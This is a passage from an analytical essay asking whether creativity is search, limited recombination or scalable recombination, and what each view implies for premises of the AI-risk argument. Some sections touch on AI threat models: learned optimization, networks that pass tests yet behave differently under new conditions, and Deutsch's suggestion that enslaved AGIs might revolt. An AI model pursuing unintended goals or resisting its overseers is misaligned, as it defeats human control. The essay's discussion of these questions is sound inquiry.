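where p is the probability that the idea comes to mind at the start, u is how useful it proves to be, and v is how much the creator already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An unlikely idea (p = 0.1) that works well (u = 0.9) and that its creator had a hunch about (v = 0.5) scores about 0.41. Solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula scores zero, because the method comes to mind at once and everybody knows it will work. The first two factors are close to Yudkowsky's definition, with low p for a low place in the search ordering and high u for a high place in the preference ordering. The third separates expertise from a lucky guess.

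In this theory, recombination is one of many ways to produce the variations. Simonton lists Koestler's bisociation as one, along with analogy, mind wandering and tinkering. He also cites the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "It takes two to invent anything", one to make up combinations and the other to choose.

Critics object that experts do not work blindly. Swanson, for example, did not try foods one after another. *The Principle of Blind Variation* replies that the knowledge guiding later attempts came from earlier trial and error and is stored in memory. That may save the theory, but it means that much of the searching has already been done, so a person or machine that inherits the results has much less left to do.

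### A target of twenty bits

Genetic algorithms are programs that produce new candidate solutions to a problem by recombining the better ones found so far. Suppose the target is a particular string of 20 binary digits. A random guess has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching it, or about one in a million, so finding it counts as 20 bits on Yudkowsky's measure.

Now the program has two parents. Parent A has only the first ten digits right, and parent B only the last ten. The program cuts both strings at the same place and joins the left part of A to the right part of B. Of the 19 places to cut, only the middle one produces the target.

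- Selecting the right child out of 19: log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 bits
- Already present in the parents: 20 − 4.2 = 15.8 bits

A defender of the first view can say that this is plainly search, because a criterion picks the winner from 19 candidates. The parents could have come from search too. A random string has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having its first ten digits right, so a program could expect to find both parents within about two thousand guesses and then need at most 19 cuts. That is roughly 500 times faster than guessing the whole string, because recombination lets the program solve the halves separately.

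The saving depends on a selector that can recognise when one half of the string is entirely correct. Parent A has ten of its twenty digits right, which is the average for a random string, so a selector that only counted correct digits would not favour it.

The odds also depend on how the program combines the parents. If it tossed a coin at each position to decide whether to copy the digit from A or B, the child would be a random string, because these parents differ at every position. The odds would then go back to one in a million. The parents contribute their 15.8 bits only because a single cut keeps each good half intact.

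Similar arithmetic has led to disagreement in biology. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a post on how much information evolution can accumulate, draws on the argument that if two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection supplies at most 3 bits per generation, because one child in eight survives. But an addendum reports that a simulation of a sexually reproducing population failed to match the post's result. In 1999, the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population gains up to about one bit per generation by mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with recombination, where G is the size of the genome in bits. The disagreement may be partly about what to count. In the 20-digit example, a choice worth 4.2 bits raises the number of correct digits from ten to twenty. So when the parents have different strengths, a little selection can produce a large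 gain through recombination.

### When nobody sets the problem

The 20-digit example fixes the possible strings and the target before the program starts, but real creators rarely have either. In the 2019 version of his framework, Wiggins concedes that creative behaviour differs from traditional AI search. No function can definitively identify a solution, and there may not be a clear problem. E measures the quality of results but is not mainly used to steer the search. The creator can also rewrite its own rules. Wiggins concludes that standard AI search is a special case of a creative system, whereas the first view makes creativity a special case of search. The difference is partly one of wording, since his creative systems also generate and evaluate candidates, but "search" in the first view covers much more than it does in a chess program.

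Johnson adds that an observer has a lot of freedom in choosing the space. Poets who gave up rhyme changed the rules if the space was rhyming verse, but only explored it if the space was grammatical English. A defender of this view can always recast a transformation as an exploration by choosing a larger space, but may not know which space to choose until the poem exists. The same goes for the search criterion, because people can often recognise creative work without having been able to define it beforehand.

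Some models let the aim itself arise during the work. In *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity*, which extends Wiggins's framework, a creator is surprised by an artefact and forms the intention to explore some part of the design space in response. The defender can reply that something made the surprise worth following up, and that this something is the criterion. The reply works, but at a price. An instruction to follow up surprises says little about what the creator will be trying to do next week, and premise 4 needs lasting goals. (Researchers who study search without any fixed objective draw a different conclusion about the danger.)

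Ritchie's *A closer look at creativity as search* repairs several gaps in the 2006 model. He notes that in such models a creator "reaches" a concept already in the universal set rather than constructing one. This is harmless as bookkeeping, since all the 20-digit strings exist in the same sense before any program writes one down. But Ritchie leaves open whether a real creative program would have separate levels for ideas and rules, or whether the framework only describes such programs from outside.

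This difference matters for *Risks from Learned Optimization*, because its argument requires the search to run inside the machine. An outsider could describe a machine's inventions as the result of search even if no search runs inside it.

### Does "search" explain anything?

If every way of inventing counts as search, the word may predict nothing. Ventura, in *No Free Lunch in the Search for Creativity*, proves something close to this. Take a finite set D of possible artefacts, one of which is the one we want, and assume it is equally likely to be any of them. Then for every search strategy,

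chance of finding it within n steps = n / |D|

where |D| is the number of artefacts in the set. The reason is simple: n steps examine n artefacts, and each is as likely as any other to be the right one. For strings of 20 digits, this gives every strategy about a 0.2 percent chance after 2,000 tries, provided it never repeats itself. To do better, a strategy must have some information about where the good answers are. In the breeding example, that information came from the parents and from the rule of cutting only once.

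Machine learning researchers usually dismiss theorems of this type because some problems occur more often than others. Ventura is less sure that this reasoning applies to creators, since nobody knows which paintings or theorems are favoured in this way.

Ventura and Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, raise a different objection, based on how rare good artefacts are. Of the 17,576 strings of three letters, 1,340 are valid Scrabble words, so a random string is a word 7.6 percent of the time. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library of every possible 410-page book. Ventura and Brown estimate very roughly that the fraction of these books containing only English words, in any order, is 10⁻⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰. Nobody could write a book by searching that library, so they conclude that creators must be doing something else.

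Their alternative is to search for short programs that take a long time to run and produce interesting artefacts. This is still search, but at a higher level, much as in Wiggins's account. Their objection therefore applies to the crude picture of a creator sifting through finished works, and does little to weaken the first view.

The first view shows that recombination is no reason to abandon the search claim. But calling recombination a kind of search adds no support for premises 1 and 2. Whether machines can far outdo people, and how soon, depends on what they know about where to look, which parts are available to combine, and how easily they can test the results. Two machines that both search could differ in all three.

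More specific theories of search have the advantage that they can be tested. Simonton concedes that blind variation looks like a tautology, since it follows from his definition of creativity, but he derives two predictions from it. Creators should produce many ideas that turn out to be useless, and their ideas should not improve steadily, so they will sometimes return to one they had put aside. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show both patterns, but one painter cannot confirm a general theory, and Simonton calls for a large, representative sample of documented cases. If highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try, the theory would fail as an account of exceptional creativity.

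Engineers can also make the label specific enough to test. In *Universe of Thoughts*, Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025) wrote a search procedure for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity and ran them on language models. The combinational procedure finds a distant analogy, extracts its mechanism and applies that to the problem. The exploratory procedure looks for solutions similar to an existing one, and the transformational procedure changes an assumption about which solutions are allowed.

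With GPT-4o, the transformational procedure did best at designing traffic control for a one-lane bridge and an electricity tariff to cut peak demand. The combinational procedure did relatively well at finding ways to bring social groups together. On 100 scientific hypothesis tasks run with a smaller model, the exploratory procedure ranked first of seven methods, winning 32.7 percent of its pairwise comparisons against 25.5 percent for the runner-up. These rankings are tentative because the design tasks had only ten runs per method and another language model judged the hypotheses. Still, all three procedures are search, and they succeeded at different things and failed in different ways. The combinational procedure often found a useful analogy but dropped the mechanism when writing the final answer. Its results improved substantially when Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani made it keep the mechanism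 through to the final answer.

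## Second view: recombination is limited by its materials, so the arguments weaken

What a search finds depends partly on its materials, and today's AI systems learn mostly from text and images that people have already produced. Proponents of the second view think that systems which only rearrange this material cannot get far beyond it. If so, some of the five premises look weaker. The proponents disagree about what the systems lack, so their arguments bear on different premises. Some reject the case for catastrophe outright. Others were writing about neural networks or mathematics, and the consequence for AI risk is an inference from their work.

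### Ability that belongs to the culture

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares large language models to stone soup. In the folktale, travellers promise to make soup from stones, and it turns out well because the villagers add carrots, onions and chicken. In a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation, she said that language models likewise get their power from the writing of millions of people. In her view, they recombine what those people knew, whereas a four-year-old can think of something new.

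*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) makes Gopnik's argument at greater length, comparing large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses much knowledge about production into one number, which buyers can use without knowing how anyone made the goods. Similarly, a large model condenses a body of text into statistical patterns, which its users can turn into new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

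People also perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues argue that large models do none of this, and that more data and computing power will not turn them into agents that do. This mainly challenges premises 3 and 4, because something like a library catalogue has no goals and no reason to seek power. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi also trace talk of superintelligence to 1990s science fiction. They write that language models "are not, in fact, optimizers", although optimizers adjust the models' parameters during training. If they are right, the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* does not apply to language models.

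Comparing a model to a catalogue describes its training material better than its abilities. Developers now connect language models to tools and run them as agents, which act, observe the result and try again. Whether such an agent has lasting goals is an empirical question that the origin of its training data cannot settle. Gopnik seems to accept this. When asked what would change her mind, she described how a system would have to behave, which was to explore the external world by itself and revise what it thought as a result.

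Farrell and colleagues also suggest that large models could use recombination to find connections between fields that no person has noticed, as Swanson did with fish oil. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the human abilities they list. Their argument therefore does little to weaken premise 1.

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras software library, gave culture an even larger role in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, which disputes premise 2. He argued that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions, and that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". A machine with a superhuman brain would depend on its surroundings in the same way. If it improved one part of the process that produces better AI, the other parts would still limit progress. Civilization as a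 whole would continue to improve its AI, but at a roughly steady pace.

Yudkowsky replied nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chollet had cited a no-free-lunch theorem, similar to Ventura's, as proof that no intelligence is general. Yudkowsky answered with a rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails,

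chance of heads on the next flip = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at about two-thirds. It starts with almost no information and gets the rest from experience, so it works for a coin with any bias. It works only where the past is a guide to the future, as it is in our world.

His best example is Go. No person could reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the masters. The program AlphaGo began with records of human games, which fits Chollet's account, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played only against itself and far surpassed human players in three days. Chollet could answer that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while AI research needs experiments that take time. Yudkowsky accepted that such bottlenecks exist. He guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster.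 At that rate, a decade of research would take about ten weeks. He calls the underlying mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and compares it to expecting a flame-resistant suit to protect someone from a supernova because a supernova is not infinitely hot. Yudkowsky had no data for the figure of 50, and Chollet's claim of steady progress was hardly better supported, so the exchange doesn't settle how large the bottlenecks are.

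### Explanations that were not in the data

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, thinks recombination lacks explanation. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), a podcast interview, he said the slogan that creativity is just mixing things together is false only in the word "just". People consist of atoms, but they are not just atoms. If every idea were just a recombination of earlier ones, a skyscraper would contain nothing that was not already there when our ancestors were banging rocks together.

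Deutsch thinks explanations let people cross gaps that evolution cannot. A lineage of dinosaurs could evolve wings only if every intermediate animal survived, but an aircraft engineer can imagine a new kind of tail, see what is wrong with it and drop the idea without building planes that crash. Evolution could not have produced a system for deflecting asteroids, because large ones hit the Earth too rarely to affect which animals survive.

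The interviewer suggested that people might have got from rocks to skyscrapers by many small recombinations, much as evolution works. Deutsch replied that evolution is not just recombination either, because it consists of variation and selection. He rejects recombination without criticism, but Simonton and Wiggins also include selection, so his disagreement with the first view is smaller than it appears.

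Deutsch (2019) differs from them more over goals. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he accepts that the quest for understanding is a search in the broadest sense, but one without a predetermined objective. In his view, objectives are themselves ideas, which a thinker creates and revises along the way. A chess program plays well because its designers have confined it to lines of play that lead to checkmate. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that can create explanations as people do, could decide mid-game to play the most interesting move instead, or refuse to play. He concludes that an AGI would be a person, with rights. His account of goals is an attack on the orthogonality thesis, which is one of the supports for premise 3.

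In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, the psychologist Steven Pinker challenged Deutsch's argument that a creative machine cannot be obedient because nobody can say in advance what knowledge a problem will require. In 1900, hardly anyone would have looked for a source of electricity in the properties of uranium, and a machine unable to think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Pinker agreed that the machine's knowledge should be unrestricted, but asked why its goals should be. Deutsch answered that the machine would have to choose between steam, solar and other paths, and that this requires values it can change.

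Pinker has the stronger argument here, for the reason Häggström gave against Müller and Cannon. Steam and solar power are both means of generating electricity, and a machine could keep switching between them without giving up that goal. Deutsch needs an example in which a machine can solve a problem only by giving up the goal of solving it, and he does not offer one.

He has separate arguments against premises 1 and 2. Any universal computer can run any computation that another can, so people could think whatever an AGI thinks, given enough time and memory, and he expects technology to provide both. He also points out that better hardware requires experiments, which take time however fast an AGI thinks, and that every copy of an AGI needs a computer that somebody must pay for. But the condition of enough time and memory is a large one. A rival that does in an afternoon what takes us a year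 is far more capable in every way that matters to premise 5, even if we could eventually follow its reasoning.

*Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Deutsch's account to reject the case for AI risk, arguing that people create explanations that past data did not contain, while language models "remix". Deutsch himself, however, expects somebody to build an AGI one day and says that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He thinks the most plausible cause of an AI catastrophe would be a revolt by AGIs that people had enslaved. His remedy is to bring AGIs up as members of an open society, which is very different from locking in a safe goal.

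### Parts that do not come apart

To combine ideas, someone must be able to separate an idea from its original context. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that standard training makes this difficult. Their evidence starts with Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing one or more of 15 images as parents of the next generation. A small neural network produced each image by calculating the colour of every point from its position. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

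Kumar and colleagues gave a network of the same layout random connection weights and trained it to copy the skull. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The copy looked identical, but the two networks worked very differently inside. The bred network represented left-right symmetry in its early layers and had separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture matched only at the final layer, and changing a weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

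They call the second pattern a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one concept in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent interfere with each other. A designer creating a new face would need symmetry as a single reusable part, which the trained network lacks. The iPhone, in their example, blended the concepts of a phone and a computer, which would have been difficult for anyone with a fragmented understanding of either.

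Kumar and colleagues offer some evidence that language models have the same problem. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but answered ten for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 gets both right. The researchers say this could mean that the model has unified its concept of addition, or only that more training data has covered the gap. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) states the difficulty formally: two representations can match on everything an observer has recorded and still differ when somebody intervenes to change something.

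The networks in the main experiment are very different from language models, since each learned a single picture. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether training on two skulls, or trillions, would lead a network to a unified representation of a skull. The hypothesis could also become impossible to refute if every success were taken to hide a fractured representation. But they predict that models will be clumsy at the edges of human knowledge, where data is scarce. Research mathematics is one such area, and the AI proofs of 2026 count against any strong version of the claim.

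Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, build on the hypothesis to argue that creativity requires understanding how ideas developed, which mechanical recombination lacks. They accept that adding outside constraints can make AI systems more creative within a field, but say the understanding then comes from outside the system. That may be a good reason to deny the system credit, but it matters less to premise 1, which is about results, as long as the outside help is available.

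Fractured concepts would therefore weaken premises 1 and 2 by an unknown amount, but they could make premise 3 more likely. A network that passes every test but behaves differently when conditions change resembles the system that kept gathering shields where there were no monsters. Kumar and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows naturally from their skull example.

### How much is already in the question

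The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), starts by accepting that AI can now prove theorems that matter to mathematicians. In May, for example, it disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ord sees this as the latest stage in a long process. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which machines took over in the twentieth century. Over the last 40 years, software has taken over much of the work of solving equations and simplifying formulas. Ord places choosing questions and opening new fields above proof.

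He imagines a machine that can prove any true statement in a microsecond. The statements that fit on one line of a journal outnumber the particles in the observable universe, so if the machine went through them in turn, the stars would burn out before it reached the unit distance problem. Being able to judge which questions are interesting would not help, because the machine could not look at them all. Mathematicians somehow arrive at good questions without producing most of the bad ones.

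Ord then estimates how much of a result is already in the question. A yes/no question together with its answer gives a proposition, and the answer is one bit, so

information in the question = information in the proposition − 1 bit

If a theorem takes 100 bits to state, the question of whether it is true contains 99 of them. If the question instead asks for an object, such as a counterexample, and the object takes 30 bits to specify, the question contains 70. Ord adds that the answer to a yes/no question supplies less than one bit if people already lean one way. If they are 90 percent sure, it supplies about 0.47 bits on average.

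From this he concludes that finding the question can be at least half the work. His arithmetic is right, but it measures information rather than effort. The one missing bit may take a century to find, and a simple program could print any number of 99-bit questions. To measure how much someone achieves by asking a good question, we would need to know how few of the possible questions are as good, as with Yudkowsky's optimization power. Nobody has the ranking of questions needed to calculate that.

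New fields matter even more to Ord, because they let people ask questions nobody could state before. Probability theory gave mathematicians expectation and variance in the seventeenth century, though nothing fundamental had prevented the ancients from inventing it. In the same century, Descartes united geometry with arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians began to study spaces of four or more dimensions, curved spaces that break Euclid's fifth axiom, and fractals. Ord says someone could have explained the key ideas of these new geometries to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand, yet nobody developed them for another two thousand years.

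He writes that there is "very little evidence either way" on whether AI can do such things, because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions. For the same reason, developers have no reliable reward for training the skill. He allows that AI may take over this work too, perhaps very quickly. The mathematician Benjamin Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, draws a firmer line by calling theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. That definition rules out machines ever replacing mathematicians, but it does not limit what machines can prove.

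Ord was not writing about catastrophe, but if he is right about the importance of choosing good questions, his point most affects the second premise, because AI research also depends on choosing them. Machines that could only answer the questions people gave them would speed up research, but people would still limit its pace.

### Which parts count as basic?

The fact that something is made of old parts does not by itself show that it is limited by them, although most of these arguments get some of their appeal from the thought that it does. Any theorem is a combination of symbols, and a keyboard has enough symbols to write down all of probability theory. Deutsch thinks that an AGI would be a computer program, and every program is a combination of a few elementary operations. If the basic parts are symbols or operations, being made of old parts rules out almost nothing.

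Larger parts give tighter limits, but only if nobody can reuse the results. Suppose the basic parts are 1,000 published findings and a machine may join any two:

- One round gives 499,500 pairs.
- If those pairs count as parts too, there are 500,500 parts, which form about 125 billion pairs.
- One more round gives roughly 8 × 10²¹.

Most of these combinations would be worthless. But someone who claims that recombination soon reaches its limit has to specify how many rounds they are assuming, because scientists can keep building on earlier results.

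Some limits hold no matter how many rounds of recombination take place. For example, adding even numbers never gives an odd number, because the sum of even numbers is always even. To show that recombination is limited in this way, a critic would have to name a property that every combination preserves and that important discoveries lack.

The best candidate for such a limit, suggested by Gopnik's emphasis on exploring the world, is that rearranging texts cannot settle a fact the texts leave open. Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, for example, still needed a clinical trial. But this limit applies only to a machine that cannot run experiments or get people to run them, and it hardly applies in pure mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments.

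Ord's history is harder to use as evidence of a limit. Descartes joined two old subjects, which sounds like Koestler's bisociation. Curved geometry came from relaxing an axiom, which recombination cannot do if it only means joining ideas. If it also includes dropping an assumption, curved geometry is one step from Euclid. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani used a fairly simple procedure to have language models change assumptions. If Euclid could have understood the new geometries in an afternoon, he already had most of the materials. He lacked a reason to pick those few changes over all the others he could have made, so the two-thousand-year delay looks like a failure of selection.

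### If the limit were real

If AI systems could only ever combine existing findings, premise 2 would weaken the most, because the supply of new methods would run out. The systems could still speed up research for a while by using what people had overlooked.

Premise 1 would still hold in a weaker form, because many of the tasks that bring power, such as fraud, persuasion and running an organisation, rely mostly on known methods, and no person has read everything written about these tasks. Premises 3 and 4 would be largely unaffected, since a system can pursue an unintended goal with unoriginal plans. Premise 5 would still hold wherever people handed over control.

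Farrell and colleagues worry about different harms, including a more uniform culture and the concentration of power in the companies that own the models. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds a danger that comes from the models' limits. Training a model to do well on average makes it worse in rare or new situations, and users may get no warning when it reaches one. Officials who relied on such a model could miss a disaster. The essay compares this to Maoist China, where provincial statistics exaggerated the harvest, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A disaster of this kind doesn't require a system with its own goals or a loss of control over one. Gopnik's remedies for AI are regulation, clear legal responsibility for misinformation and limits on concentrated power, which suit such dangers better than those of a machine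 with its own goals.

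## Third view: recombination is enough, and machines can do far more of it

If people mostly invent by combining what they already have, a machine that can only combine may not be at much of a disadvantage. It can also hold far more material in memory than a person and try more combinations. Supporters of the third view therefore think recombination makes premises 1 and 2 more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel comes closest to stating this view. The research that supports it covers patents, scientific papers and economic growth, not catastrophic risk, so its bearing on the premises is an inference.

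### How much of human invention is combination?

The United States Patent Office labels each patent with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin in measurement or testing. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) treated the codes as building blocks and tracked them through US patents from 1790 to 2010. They found that 77 percent of patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, compared with about 12 percent by the end of the period.

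New codes became much rarer after about 1870, while new combinations kept coming at the same rate:

new combinations ≈ 0.6 × new patents

About six in ten patents combined a set of technologies that no earlier patent had combined. Inventors have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but many of the rest are probably not worth trying, such as Youn and colleagues' example of an espresso-making toothbrush.

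These figures depend on how examiners describe inventions, which may differ from how inventors think of them. A set of codes also counts as new fairly easily, since a set of five can be new even if earlier patents had already joined every pair in it. That may be why Clancy (2018) found in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* that patents have made fewer and fewer novel connections since the 1950s. In models like these, inventors can use up, or "fish out", the pool of ideas unless someone adds new connections.

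Scientists combine ideas too, and Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, measured which combinations do well. They took 17.9 million papers and counted how often each pair of journals appeared in the same reference list. They then shuffled the citations at random, keeping the number to and from each paper the same, to see how often each pair would occur by chance. The score for a pair is

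z = (observed count − average count by chance) / standard deviation of the count by chance

A positive score means the pair is more common than chance would produce, and a negative score means it is rarer. In 1980, for example, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues used a paper's median score to measure how conventional it was overall. They counted a paper as containing some unusual pairings if its 10th-percentile score was below zero. They called a paper a hit if it was in the top 5 percent for citations after eight years.

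| Type of paper | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Highly conventional overall, with some unusual pairings | 9.11 |
| Highly conventional overall, without unusual pairings | 5.82 |
| Less conventional overall, with some unusual pairings | 5.33 |
| Less conventional overall, without unusual pairings | 2.05 |

The papers with the most impact were more conventional than roughly 90 percent of the others. Unusual combinations helped most when the rest of the paper was conventional. This pattern favors language models, which are trained on the standard literature in many fields, but it also suggests that a machine would gain little by combining ever more distant ideas.

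Reference lists are imperfect evidence of where ideas came from. Uzzi and colleagues point out that Newton presented his laws of gravitation in accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in finding them. Both studies also count ordinary and great work together. A new field as important as probability theory would start as a handful of papers among millions, so we cannot learn from the averages whether such fields arise by combination.

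### Patel's change of mind

Patel once asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, why language models that know so much about so many fields had not connected that knowledge to make discoveries. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that AI systems now do this in mathematics and have settled hundreds of important questions, including one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

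Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030. He does not think today's systems are close to such general ability, and remarks in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He expects narrow skill at AI research to produce general ability by allowing as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

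Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has been much better at proofs and counterexamples than at new theories. But he observes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions or open new fields. He also thinks the weakness matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so they value the idea of topology more than the answer to any one conjecture. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models smarter, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. Persistence and an ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields help in finding such methods, and AI systems have already shown both in mathematics.

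His example is the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind modern language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that somebody could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a technique that lets a network work out which parts of its input are relevant to each other.

Ord's story about Euclid has the same structure, but the delay was two thousand years instead of two. Ord concludes that new ideas are hard to find even when the materials are available, and Patel concludes that a tireless recombiner would have found the transformer sooner. Both could be right, because the transformer was easier to test. Anyone who put one together could train it and see whether it translated better than existing systems. Someone who relaxed one of Euclid's axioms would have had no comparable measure of whether the idea was promising.

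Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, argues that finding a good score is most of the work in AI research, because systems learn to exploit a bad one. Patel replies that AI research already has good scores, such as how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a system trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that better learning methods tend to help with many tasks at once. The transformer, for example, turned out to be good at generating images too.

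This is a reasonable answer to the worry that AI research has nothing to measure, but a weaker one to the worry about exploitation. It also leaves out how expensive measuring can be, since testing whether a new training method works at large scale may require training a large model.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026), who writes about AI research, agrees with Patel that experiments will become much easier. He expects models to surpass people within a few years at engineering the large computer systems used for training. He does not expect this to make the models "dramatically different in nature", and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as engineering gets easier. He and Patel therefore disagree mainly about how much the additional experiments would achieve.

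### A machine that daydreams

The essayist Gwern answered Patel's original question with a design for a machine. *LLM Daydreaming* (Gwern, 2025) starts from the observation that people often have ideas when they are thinking about nothing in particular. A language model does no work until someone gives it a task. Gwern proposes a loop that would run in the background:

1. Pick two concepts at random from a large store.
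2. Have one model, the generator, look for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. Have another model, the critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that the loop can combine them with something else later.

Because of the last step, the loop only needs to combine two things at a time. Once it has stored a useful pair, it can combine that pair with a third concept. It would miss a combination of three concepts if no two of them were interesting together, but Gwern suspects that such cases are too rare to be worth pursuing.

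Almost all the pairs would be useless, so the process would be expensive. Gwern guesses that it might multiply costs by up to 20, a "daydreaming tax" that few ordinary users would pay. AI companies might pay it, though, to produce training data for cheaper models.

When Gwern wrote about this loop, language models had not made a major discovery. They have since made many without it, usually on problems that people had already stated. The loop is still relevant to Ord's argument because it doesn't need a person to choose the questions.

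The critic is likely to be the weak point. Suppose the store holds 1,000 concepts, which form 499,500 pairs, and one pair in 10,000 leads to a good idea, giving about 50 good ideas. If the critic accepts all of them but also accepts one bad idea in 1,000, it adds about 500 bad ones. Ten out of eleven additions to the store would be bad, and the loop would go on to combine them. Gwern wonders whether outside experts would need to review ideas before the loop saved them. A proof checker could do much of this review in mathematics, but not in medicine.

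### More ideas than anyone can test

The economist Martin Weitzman saw the same difficulty in the economy as a whole. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares invention to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to make new ones. With n ideas, the number of possible crosses is

pairs = n(n − 1) / 2

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay by the economist Matt Clancy, works through an example in which 1 percent of pairs are any good. A stock of 100 ideas forms 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. In the next round, inventors test the pairs they have not tried yet, and so on. If we round down each time, the stock of ideas grows like this:

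100 → 149 → 209 → 316 → 596 → 1,871 → 17,591

Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then explodes. The history of average income has a similar shape, with many centuries of near stagnation followed by a steep rise. But over the past hundred years, income per person has grown at a very steady rate, which does not fit an explosion.

Weitzman's explanation is that testing ideas takes resources. In Clancy's example, each test costs $1 million. The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020, so it could pay for 21 million tests a year if it spent everything on them. That would cover the roughly 1.6 million untried pairs among 1,871 ideas, but not the 153 million among 17,591. Once there are more pairs than the economy can test, more ideas make no difference, and progress depends on how much testing people can pay for.

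Whether growth runs away therefore depends on what happens to testing as technology improves. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose that it improves at a rate

dA/dt = k · Aᵖ

where k is a constant and p measures how strongly existing technology helps to produce more.

- If p is less than 1, technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If p equals 1, technology grows by a steady percentage. This happens if each discovery generates enough income to pay for a fixed number of new tests.
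- If p is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the equation reaches infinity in a finite time.

For example, if p is 2 and A starts at 1, the solution is A = 1/(1 − kt). With k = 0.1 per year, technology takes five years to double and another two and a half to double again. It becomes infinite after ten years. Real technology can't become infinite, so the equation would stop applying when chips, electricity or time for experiments ran short.

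AI could raise p because it can do some AI research itself, while p would fall if discoveries became harder to find. Recombination is compatible with any of the three cases, so it does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion would happen. Premise 2 does not strictly require p to be above 1, because a steady growth rate could still be too fast for people to keep up with.

### What a million times more tests would buy

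In Clancy's example, each idea is either good or useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how good the best idea is. He treats each combination of ingredients as a recipe with a randomly chosen value, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have tested. He reports that the economist George Akerlof once responded to this kind of arithmetic by asking whether most combinations weren't like "chicken ice cream".

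Suppose that very good recipes are exponentially rare, so that the chance of a recipe being worth more than x is

P(value > x) = e^(−θx)

where a larger θ makes good recipes rarer. After K tests, we would expect to have found K · e^(−θx) recipes worth more than x. The best recipe will be close to the value at which this number falls to one:

K · e^(−θx) = 1, so x = ln K / θ

If θ is 1, the average recipe is worth one unit. Testing a million times as many recipes then adds ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 units, to the value of the best one. Going from a thousand tests to a billion would therefore triple the best recipe's value, from about 7 units to about 21.

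The gain depends heavily on how rare the very best recipes are. The same rule gives these results for four standard distributions:

| How recipe values vary | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 billion | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.1 | 6.0 | About 2 times |
| Exponential (θ = 1) | 6.9 | 20.7 | 3 times |
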